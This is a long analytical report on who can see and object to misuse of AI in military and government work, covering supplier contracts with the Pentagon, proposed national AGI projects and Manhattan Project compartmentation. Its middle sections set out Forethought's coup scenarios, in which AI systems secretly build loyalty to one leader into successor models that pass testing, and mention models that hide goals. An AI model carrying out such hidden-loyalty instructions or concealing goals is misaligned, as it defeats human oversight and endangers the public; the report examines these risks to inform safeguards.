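On August 27 the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. It also held that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, because a supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies had warned in a brief that the government's actions would discourage debate among the people best placed to understand the technology's potential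 for "catastrophic misuse".

The government had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Anthropic had to challenge in a different court. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one, so the August victory did not stop the Pentagon from excluding Claude. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough, Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

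Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Later that month, Morse expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

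Whatever the final outcome, other suppliers have seen how much a dispute with the Pentagon can cost. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if all the government's measures stood. The Pentagon objected to much more than one question, mainly to Anthropic's contract terms and public statements. Even so, a company that hears a worrying rumor about its model now has a strong commercial reason not to ask about it. Without such inquiries, staff would rarely recognize misuse, even at suppliers where they would be willing to object.

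### Google's letter and Google's contract

On April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The employees warned that unless Google refused, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". One organizer called classified work "by definition opaque". Google had proposed contract language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human control. The organizers replied that the company could not enforce such language, because Pentagon policy forbids outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems.

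The next day Google confirmed that it had signed. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reported these terms:

- The Pentagon can connect its own software to Google's Gemini models on classified networks, for "any lawful government purpose".
- Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack suitable human control.
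- The government can request changes to Gemini's safety settings and content filters.

Experts interviewed in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that the second term placed no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the third as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful use. Google's engineers would get a hint about what the military was doing if they were asked to loosen one particular filter, but would learn very little if they were asked to loosen all of them.

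Google's leaders told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Nolan that the memo had not explicitly acknowledged the agreement, which many colleagues still did not know about. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, a quarter of the Maven total. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Layoffs had also made workers more cautious, and a third of the original signatories had asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation. The smaller number of signatures is therefore weak evidence that Google's staff cared less than in 2018.

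In February Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for drone swarms. The company cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web reported that records seen by Bloomberg indicated the decision followed an internal ethics review. The reviewers could judge the contest entry because they knew what it was for, but they could not judge a general model the same way without knowing who would use it or for what tasks.

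### OpenAI's cleared engineers

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work at the end of February 2026 and promised to see more of how its models were used than its rivals could. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said it would supply its models only through the cloud and run its own "safety stack", the set of filters and classifiers around a model. Engineers with security clearances would work alongside the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI said this would let it verify independently that nobody was using its models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make certain high-stakes decisions automatically.

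The contract nevertheless allowed "all lawful purposes". The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI negotiated additions after critics objected to the contract's vague wording. The new text prohibits anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

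This arrangement is better than delivering a model and then having no way to see how it is used. A classifier that checks every prompt could flag a nightly search of politicians' messages, and a cleared researcher could then ask about it. But OpenAI did not say in its statement how many people it would clear, which logs they could read, or who would decide whether a flagged prompt broke the contract.

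Suppose one of the cleared engineers gets a complaint that the model keeps confusing two people with similar names. She might see the names, and perhaps that the telephone numbers are American. She could estimate from the volume of requests whether the task involved a few dozen people or millions. She would not necessarily know whether there was a court order. An official could tell her that the two people were suspected foreign agents. The contract bans only intentional surveillance of Americans, so she could not be sure of a breach without knowing what the user intended.

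Need-to-know could also keep a cleared employee away from the relevant work. If ten cleared employees all understood an abuse and each had an independent 10% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be about 65%. If only two had access to the compartment where it was happening, the chance would fall to 19%.

Even a cleared engineer who recognized an abuse might be unable to explain it to her employer, because the executives who can end the contract would need clearances and a need-to-know to hear the details. She could go to an inspector general but could not simply tell her team at headquarters what she had seen.

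| Company | What its staff can see of classified use | Protection against domestic mass surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before its exclusion | No prompts or risk scores | A ban in the contract, with no technical enforcement |
| Google | No queries or outputs, according to The Next Web | A statement that the system "should not be used for" it |
| OpenAI | Whatever its classifiers and cleared staff have access to | A ban on intentional use, the company's own safeguards and a right to end the contract |

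### The Pentagon's case against supplier oversight

The Pentagon holds that the military should be able to use AI for any lawful purpose without the supplier's oversight or approval. *Pentagon gives AI firm ultimatum* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Hegseth compared Anthropic's restrictions to being told he could not use a particular aircraft for a mission. A senior official said that surveillance and automated targeting were not the issue, since a human is always involved and "the department always follows the law".

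Officials also raised practical concerns. One told Axios that the boundaries of Anthropic's two banned categories were unclear, and that the military could not negotiate individual cases or have Claude unexpectedly refuse a task. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception. Planners feared that they might come to depend on Palantir's software and then lose part of it in the middle of an operation, and that troops could die while an executive in San Francisco considered a request.

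There is also a democratic argument against giving suppliers a veto. Voters choose the president, and Congress can question the secretary of war, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. A supplier could use a veto for commercial or political reasons, and the public could not remove the people responsible. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Karp favored limits on how domestic agencies use AI, but told Mathews that the military should have "wide license" because China, Russia and Iran would build such systems anyway. He also said the Pentagon had no plans to use the products on Americans.

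These are good reasons to deny a supplier control over a military operation, but weaker reasons to keep it from learning afterwards what its model did, since a report delivered a month later could not disrupt the operation. Officials rejected that too, telling Axios that it was unworkable to argue over individual uses with Anthropic "before or after the fact". A useful report would also have to reveal secrets about targets and methods to company staff, any of whom could leak them or attract foreign spies.

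The Pentagon's assurance also depends on who decides what is lawful. A promise to act only for lawful purposes would not have prevented Stellar Wind, because the officials running it said it was lawful.

The phone companies could decide each day whether to keep sending records, but an AI company may never face a similar decision after it delivers its model. Once the Pentagon had installed Claude, the model could not change or degrade by itself, and Anthropic could not switch it off. If Anthropic had discovered an abuse and refused to cooperate further, it could have withheld future models, but the one already on the network would have kept working.

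## What would staff be able to see in a government-led AGI project?

A government-led AGI project is a proposed national program that would bring the most advanced AI development under state direction. It would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. The engineers who train a company's AI model know what it can do, even if they cannot see how the military uses it. In a government-led project, many of these engineers would work inside compartments themselves.

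Some staff might then not know what the newest model could do, let alone what its users were doing with it. The project might also have few staff, because AI systems could do much of the work.

### Two proposals from 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the future of AI. In one of them, "The Project", he predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by about 2027 or 2028. He thought companies might work for the state much as defense contractors do, and did not expect outright nationalization. He expected a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. He argued that no start-up could protect such a system from Chinese spies, and that the government would not leave a technology of such military importance in private hands.

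That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The commission wanted Congress to give leading AI, cloud and data center companies long-term contracts and funding. It gave little detail about how the program would work.

The core team Aschenbrenner describes would be about as large as the group at Google that knew of Dragonfly, and somebody in that group leaked it. But Google's engineers mainly risked their jobs. Researchers with security clearances would also risk prison, and if the project divided them into compartments, each would have less to leak.

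### What the government had done by late 2026

None of the US government's public AI measures in 2026 amounts to a government-led AGI project. These measures give officials early access to companies' models, some influence over who can use them and, if Congress funds them, more government-owned computers. The companies still employ the researchers and decide what to build.

The early access stems from an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a classified process for identifying the most advanced models by their ability to attack and defend computer networks. The agencies also had to write a voluntary framework that would let the government and selected partners examine those models for up to 30 days before release.

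*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the White House had finished its framework for testing AI models but would not disclose the contents. The framework is unclassified, but its benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and officials shared its details only with companies that attended a closed meeting on August 4. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published it on September 10. An engineer at one of these companies may therefore not know which abilities the government tests for, or what score would raise concern.

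Companies take part voluntarily, and the order rules out a licensing system. But Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst cited by 高, thought a company could not really refuse once the White House saw a security risk in its model. Two events in June support her view. The Commerce Department used an export control directive to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Then OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. OpenAI kept control of the model's development.

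On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a safety accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models pursue the goals that developers intend), have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an external auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Companies that follow it will have a few people who can see across the whole business. But an auditor of Anthropic's controls would learn little about classified uses that Anthropic cannot observe.

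Trump also signed an executive order on "super intelligence" that day. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", although the order's title could suggest a program to build superintelligence. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, likewise reported a change to the preferred wording in official documents and communications.

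The budget request comes closer to a national project. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this a "sovereign AI arsenal". The department wants to replace scattered clusters of AI chips with a joint system that includes government-owned computers. Regional centers would support a "strategic training core", so the government might be able to train large models itself.

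Much of this computing would take place in compartmented facilities. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal initiative", which probably overlaps with the larger request. The initiative includes several data centers accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, the secure sites where people like Ana handle compartmented intelligence. However, the request covers computers and buildings, and the Pentagon was still hurrying to adopt companies' commercial models. The Department of War also asked for $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", which is harder to judge because the department gave the details only at a higher classification.

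The department may never get most of the $46 billion, because the request depends on a special budget bill worth $350 billion. Lackey (2026), whose company sells AI planning software to the military, noted in July in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that leading Republican appropriators doubted the bill would pass. After the midterm elections, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, thought the bill was probably no longer an option. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the money sought in that bill into the regular budget, but they prioritized missile defense, drones and munitions.

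Trump has also suggested creating an "AI Force", a new military branch like the Space Force (Graham, *Trump floats creating an 'AI Force'*, September 2026). Such a branch could one day house an AGI project, but so far it is only an idea.

### Exclusive access to the best models

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that concentrating AI development would help someone seize power. It focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. If only a few executives or officials could use such a system, they would have a large advantage over anyone who might stop them.

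Access to the best models could become exclusive if fewer organizations build them. Rising costs might drive some developers out, or a government might merge several into one project. A developer could also pull far ahead once its AI is better than people at AI research. Exclusive access could make misuse harder to recognize, as well as concentrating power. While several companies have similar models, engineers at one can make a good guess at what another's model could do if misused. If a single project were years ahead, nobody outside it would have experience with a comparable model.

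Access could also narrow within a project. Forethought expects that leaders could demand sole use of the newest models "on security or productivity grounds". These reasons would often be valid, since each extra user is another person a spy might recruit, and computing time is expensive. A staff member who found that she could use only last year's model would probably assume that she had no need-to-know for the new one. The same restriction would keep her from discovering that the new model could take over a network of military drones.

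With exclusive access to the AI systems, a small group could try to seize power in several ways. It could have the AI design autonomous weapons without human engineers who could report the work, or hack the military's existing robots and drones. The group would not have to control all the armed forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept others from intervening. It could also have the AI look for weaknesses in constitutional safeguards or plan its propaganda.

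Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, if the system used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. The estimate depends heavily on that condition, but far fewer copies would be enough to replace the roughly 3,000 people cleared for Stellar Wind.

### Who could notice a takeover by AI staff?

Two of Forethought's examples fit together as a sequence. In the first, a company trains an AI to replace its senior engineers and has it follow any legal instruction. In the second, a chief executive has an obedient AI workforce build "secret loyalties" into later models, so that they appear to serve the public but covertly serve him. The official in charge of a national project could give the same order.

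| Step | Who could notice | What they would see |
|---|---|---|
| Managers reject ethical limits on the AI that will replace senior engineers | The engineers who asked for the limits | A business decision in favor of productivity |
| The leader replaces staff with the AI | Everyone who loses a job or a colleague | Ordinary automation |
| The leader tells the AI to make the next models secretly loyal to him | Anyone who reads his instructions to it, perhaps nobody | An unmistakable abuse, if a record exists |
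| Those models build the same loyalty into their successors | Auditors with access to the models, training data and code | Possibly nothing unusual |
| The military buys the successors and tests them | Military testers | Systems that pass their tests |
| The systems carry out a coup | Everyone | The abuse, too late to prevent it |

Many people could observe the first two steps, but neither is an abuse in itself. A worried engineer could only report that the company might regret its decision. The third step is plainly an abuse, but in this sequence an AI prepares the training data, writes the code and checks the results. In an ordinary laboratory people would do that work, and the abuse would be hard to hide because any of them might ask why a model should favor one man.

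Compartmentation would make the auditors' job harder. The leader's instructions might be in one compartment, the training data in another and the military's test results in a third. An auditor who could see only the test results would have no reason to object if the system had passed. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide a goal until a suitable moment, so the danger is more than speculation. But nobody has shown that a hidden loyalty could survive several generations of models and careful testing. The sequence also assumes that the AI carries out the third instruction without refusing or telling anyone.

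Another example from Forethought involves no secrecy. A popular president announces that AI systems will take over work throughout the executive branch and must give priority to his directives. Newspapers protest and officials resign, but he goes ahead and AI systems fill the vacant posts. People recognize the danger at once, so ending compartmentation throughout the government would not help. Their objections fail because the president no longer needs them to do the work.

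### Kokotajlo's prediction of a few dozen people

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thought the first AGI would probably be a close secret for some months. He expected only a few teams, the project's leaders and its security staff to know what the latest systems could do. Within that group, a few dozen people would have the job of finding out whether the systems were trustworthy. A similarly small number of company leaders and selected officials would read the resulting reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

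He gave several reasons to expect this. He estimated that companies already took about three to nine months to announce a new capability. They would probably tighten their security and divide their staff more strictly. AGI would also let them continue their research with fewer people than Google needed for Maven or Dragonfly. Their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition or a government order to stop.

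Kokotajlo also explained why a misuser would want to include the White House. If a project hid its work from the president, an employee could warn him and he might shut it down. If the project's leaders had already told him that the technology was dangerous and that China must not get it, he would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor. The White House could also help suppress or discredit the employee's report. This would make a government-led project harder to expose than a private one, because the most powerful person an insider could report to would already be a partner in it.

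Events in 2026 fit parts of this prediction. The White House has become involved in the release of frontier models, keeps its testing thresholds classified, and revealed the framework's details only to the companies at its meeting. But these rules apply to models that companies intend to release, and the September accord calls for external auditors. Neither measure shows how many people inside a company know about its most advanced system.

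### Why Kokotajlo came to favor openness

Kokotajlo once thought that openness about AGI would be bad for humanity because it would start a race that somebody would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to grab power. It seemed better to him for well-meaning people to build it first. He changed his mind partly because rivals now seemed to be racing about as hard as they could whether or not anyone announced a breakthrough, and the Chinese government would probably learn of one through spying. He also thought he had underestimated how strongly even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

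He does not want companies to publish their model weights, which terrorists could use. Under his proposals, the public would know what the latest systems can do, and could criticize the people making decisions about them. Companies would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. They would also publish a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the system is safe, and let employees criticize it in public without prior approval. He thinks these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the study of the models' dangers.

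Employees' freedom to comment would do the most to help insiders recognize misuse. Someone who noticed an odd training run could mention it, and a colleague with related information might make the connection. Publishing capabilities would help less. If everyone knew that a model could map a politician's entire circle of contacts, outsiders would have good reason to ask whether an official was using it for that. The use would then be a shallower secret, in Pozen's terms, but outsiders still wouldn't know whether it was happening.

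The argument also depends on how rivals would behave. If an announcement made China or another company speed up, the public would gain oversight, but the race would become more dangerous. Kokotajlo says he is not confident about the argument or the particular policies.

### Could a project of this size stay hidden?

A project in which AI did most of the research might improve its models very quickly, a process that forecasters call an intelligence explosion. In 2025 some of them debated whether a company or government could let this happen in secret. Those who thought it possible pointed out that AI workers do not go home, that their employer can monitor everything they do, and that it can erase what they remember. Skeptics raised these objections:

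- The data centers would be enormous, and anyone with satellite images could see them.
- A company would need customers and investors, and it would have to show both of them something impressive.
- People leak, and the discovery would matter so much that some of them would feel obliged to.

The first objection is weaker than it looks, since companies are building huge data centers anyway and nobody can tell from above whether a building is used to serve customers or to run secret research. The second has less force against a government, which can fund a project without selling anything, but it still has some. The Department of War had to describe its $46 billion plan to Congress, and the public could read about it. Hiding a sum that large would be much harder than hiding the $2.4 billion whose details are classified.

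Leaks become less likely as AI replaces people, and a leaker might also struggle to convince anyone. Companies have made so many dramatic claims about AI that the public could dismiss the leaker's account as hype, particularly if they had no documents to support it.

All three objections concern whether outsiders would learn that the project existed. Even if they did, a particular misuse within it could still be a deep secret.

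### Fewer people who understand, or fewer people

Compartmentation and automation both reduce the chance that someone objects to an abuse, given by 1 − (1 − qs)^N. Compartmentation lowers q, the share of participants who can recognize the abuse, while automation lowers N, the number of participants. The next table compares the two effects, again assuming a 1% chance that a person who recognizes the abuse acts on it (s = 1%).

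| People who take part | Chance of an objection if all can recognize the abuse | Chance of an objection if 2% can |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 18% |
| 400 | 98% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 2% |
| 30 | 26% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.2% |

With 10,000 people, even strict compartmentation leaves about 200 who understand, so somebody would probably object. Compartmentation makes the most difference at around 400 people, where it reduces the chance that anyone objects from 98% to 8%. Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred would be in this range. At 30 people, roughly the few dozen in Kokotajlo's prediction, the chance would be only 26% even if everyone knew everything.

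Access rules therefore matter more than automation as long as hundreds of people take part. If a program automated half of its 1,000 jobs but let the remaining 500 people see the whole operation, there would still be a 99% chance that someone would object. Once AI has replaced all but a few dozen people, the main obstacle to an objection is how few people remain. Letting them see the whole operation would still help, but it could no longer make an objection likely.

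The two effects partly overlap. Suppose that 1,000 people take part in an operation, 20 of them understand it, and AI then replaces the other 980. The chance that at least one of the 20 objects is still 18%. The misuser gains only by removing the people who might have guessed the truth from fragments. In the earlier example, such guesses raised the chance of an objection to 50%.

Automation would help the misuser much more if it replaced people who understood what their work was for. One AI could replace the analyst who reads the politicians' messages, and another could replace the lawyer who checks the targets. Forethought warns that a leader could eventually replace even his closest supporters with AI.

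Automation could also let each remaining person see more of the program. Unlike Ana with her telephone numbers, somebody who directs several hundred AI agents through a whole investigation has to tell them what to look for. If a program shrank from 1,000 people to 50 while the share who understood it rose from 2% to 40%, it would still have 20 informed people. But this depends on the leader giving people such broad tasks, and a cautious leader planning misuse would divide the tasks or keep them for himself.

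A leader who needs only 20 people can also choose them more carefully than one who needs 1,000 and has to accept some he hardly knows. Kokotajlo mentions that a security team might use AI to monitor the network and identify employees who could be leaking. Careful selection and fear of being caught would both lower s.

### The case for a single project

Supporters of a government-led project can accept that insiders would see less and still think that competing companies are worse. Companies in a close race may shorten their safety tests because a rival is about to release a better model. If the US government combined them, the project could slow down whenever a test gave a worrying result, at least if it had a comfortable lead over China. Without that lead, a single project would replace a race between companies with one between countries.

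Security is the other main argument for a government-led project. A foreign government that stole the model weights could misuse the same AI against its own people or Americans. A state project could vet its staff and keep its computers in guarded facilities more easily than a company that serves the public.

Unlike a private company, a national project would also answer to an elected president and to Congress. Inspectors would have one place to examine instead of six, but this would help only if they could get in. The most secret special access programs are exempt from the normal requirement to notify Congress, and if the president were the one misusing the AI, he would also be in charge of the project.

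Forethought advises avoiding a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and protecting any plan for one against coups from the start. It also sees a serious risk in having several companies, since an executive or official could misuse any one of them. This position seems reasonable, because racing could become so dangerous that a single project would be safer. Supporters of a single project would still have to explain how anyone inside it could recognize an abuse by its leaders.

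One partial remedy is to decide in advance what information must leave the compartments. Forethought recommends that developers share what their models can do, the written rules for how the models should behave, and how they are using their computing power. Reading the rules could show whether a model must obey the law or one official when the two conflict. Records of computing use would be especially helpful in a heavily automated project, because thousands of AI workers need a lot of computing power. If a tenth of the project's computers were working for an office with no recorded task, an inspector could ask what they were doing without first seeing a target list.

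## How strong is the security case for compartmenting AI work?

Under compartmentation, a spy, an employee with a grudge or an engineer who leaves a laptop on a train can expose only what their own compartment contains. Background checks should keep out the first two, but investigators sometimes misjudge people, and people change after they join. Compartmentation limits the damage when that happens, even if nobody ever identifies the spy.

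The chance of a spy can be calculated in the same way as the chance of an objection. Suppose a program has 1,000 staff, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being a spy. The chance of at least one spy is then 63%. If everybody can see everything, that is also the chance that an enemy gets everything. If the program is divided into ten compartments of 100 people each, the enemy still has a 63% chance of learning something, but only about a 10% chance of getting the information in any particular compartment and practically no chance of getting it all.

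If a secret is also the evidence of abuse, a program that cuts the number of people who could betray the secret also cuts the number who could recognize the abuse. In AI work, the secret and the evidence are sometimes different information.

### What an AI program has to protect

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on the weights because they combine the results of all the computing power, data and research that went into a model. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights could run such a model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring, for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

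The owner of a stolen AI model cannot undo the theft. The model's weights are a file of numbers that works as well for the thief as for the owner, who cannot find every copy or switch any of them off. By contrast, an agency can change a stolen password and can sometimes get an exposed informant out of the country. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked beyond recovery by 2024. Newer models overtake a stolen one, but it can still do whatever harm it could do on the day of the theft.

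Training methods are harder to guard. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to leak in casual conversation. A thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method, but the method can improve every model the thief then builds.

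An AI program also has to protect knowledge of dangerous capabilities, such as a reliable way to make a model break into a power company's network. If the model does intelligence or military work, the program has to protect those operations too.

| What needs protection | Who has to have it | What other insiders lose if they can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The computers that run the model and a few engineers | Very little, because they can watch how people use a model without being able to copy it |
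| Training methods | Researchers | A chance to notice that someone is building a hidden loyalty into a model |
| Dangerous capabilities | Testers and some users | Knowledge of what a misuser could do with the model |
| Operations | Operators, analysts and lawyers | The targets and the legal authority, which together reveal an abuse |

The security case is strongest for the weights, where strict protection also hides the least from staff. RAND noted that most uses of the weights do not require flexible access to read them in full, so engineers can work through interfaces that resist copying. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that the strictest rules would affect only small groups working directly on the most advanced models. Kokotajlo supports openness but would still keep the weights secret.

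Compartmentation is hardest to judge for operations, because a list of targets is what a foreign spy most wants to steal and also what Ana, the imagined engineer, would have to see to recognize an abuse.

### General Groves and the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the model for the US-China commission's AGI proposal, shows both what compartmentation can protect and its drawbacks. General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the project in September 1942, called compartmentation "the very heart of security" in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). His rule was that each person should know everything necessary for their job and nothing else.

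At its peak the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people, according to AI Frontiers. Most were builders and plant workers who did not know what they were helping to make. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women separated uranium isotopes by keeping the needles on control panels within a set range. Their supervisors told them only which way to turn the dials.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, got looser rules for his scientists. Lecturers told new arrivals plainly that they were there to build a bomb. Scientific staff from any group could attend a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's main problems. Groves disliked this but tolerated it. In exchange, the Army isolated the whole site, censored the mail and restricted travel.

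Oppenheimer argued that scientists could not design the bomb if each knew only a fragment of the work. In 1944 Los Alamos discovered that its simplest design would not work with plutonium and had to reorganize around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. The new design required nuclear physicists, chemists, metallurgists and explosives experts who understood one another's problems.

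### What Fuchs and Hall gave away

Two scientists at Los Alamos independently told the Soviet Union about implosion. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had begun passing secrets in 1941 while working on Britain's bomb program. He came to the United States with a British team in late 1943 and worked in New York on separating uranium. In August 1944 he moved to the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where his work included calculations for implosion. In 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

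Theodore Hall, a Harvard graduate, arrived at the laboratory at 18 and worked on experiments, including some on implosion. He was junior, but his job put him close to the central problem. In October 1944, on leave in New York, he told Soviet contacts about the laboratory and its work. Because Moscow had two sources, it could check one against the other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet program a year or two.

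Compartmentation cannot keep a secret from someone whose work requires it. Oppenheimer's colloquium probably widened what both men knew, but Fuchs would have seen the implosion calculations even under Groves's stricter rule, because his job was to do them.

Compartmentation worked better against David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos who made parts for the explosives work. He passed on rough sketches and what he had picked up in the workshop, which were much less useful than Fuchs's account because he did not understand the physics. George Koval, a Soviet agent in the US Army, had more access than his rank suggested. He monitored radiation at Oak Ridge and later at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, which gave him a good reason to visit many buildings. Because safety work crosses compartments, it can help a spy collect secrets as well as help an honest person recognize an abuse.

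### Was the secret kept from Congress but not from Moscow?

Critics of the Manhattan Project's secrecy are roughly right that it kept the bomb from Congress but not from Moscow. Congress funded the project, which cost about $2 billion, but hardly any members knew what the money was for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to leave it alone, and he did. Officials briefed a handful of congressional leaders in 1944 because they needed help getting the money approved.

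Truman was told little more as vice president. He got his first full briefing on April 25, 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president. By then Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on the British and American work for more than three years. When Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Joseph Stalin that July, Stalin showed little surprise.

The saying leaves out Germany and Japan, which the United States was fighting. As far as historians know, neither learned anything that would have helped it build a bomb. Groves's system worked against these two countries, which had no sympathizers in the laboratories, but failed against the Soviet Union, which had several.

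Compartmentation may exclude overseers better than it excludes spies, because a spy hired into a secret program learns whatever the job requires, while a senator who asks from outside is told nothing. But a few officials decided to keep Congress uninformed about the Manhattan Project, and the rules for ordinary staff did not require them to. Stimson could have briefed Truman's committee without telling the machinists anything more.

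### What compartmentation cost the project

The physicist Leo Szilard led the campaign in 1939 to keep fission research from the Nazis, but he later became one of compartmentation's fiercest critics inside the Manhattan Project. He thought it had delayed the bomb by a year or more, because it kept scientists from putting together the evidence early enough that factories could separate enough uranium for one. His estimate is a guess about what would have happened without compartmentation. He was also hardly neutral, since he and Groves detested each other and Groves had agents follow him.

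The physicist Richard Feynman gave two more specific examples in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. In one, young soldiers with technical training ran the laboratory's calculating machines without knowing why, and finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them what the numbers were for, they worked at night, invented better methods and finished nine problems in three months. The better methods account for much of the ninefold increase, but the soldiers had not looked for them until they knew the purpose.

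His other, more alarming example is from Oak Ridge, where staff were storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because nobody had told them enough about the material to recognize the danger. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed, and Oppenheimer insisted that his laboratory could not answer for the safety of the plant unless its staff knew how the uranium behaved. After Feynman explained it to them, the engineers redesigned parts of the plant. They were competent and their own lives were at risk, but they had missed the hazard until somebody from another compartment saw it.

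### Dissent from the people who understood

In the summer of 1945, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, who knew what the project was for, objected to the planned use of the bomb. A committee of seven under the physicist James Franck, with Szilard among them, finished a report on June 11. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. A few days later, a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, considered the alternatives and advised that it saw no acceptable substitute for military use.

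Szilard then wrote a petition asking the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender, and to weigh the moral responsibility even then. The July 17 version had 70 signatures. It had to go through official channels, which meant through Groves, and it reached Stimson's office on August 1. Truman apparently never saw it.

The laboratory's director also polled 150 of the Chicago scientists that July. Only 23 favored using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 69, wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and the rest preferred a milder use or no use at all.

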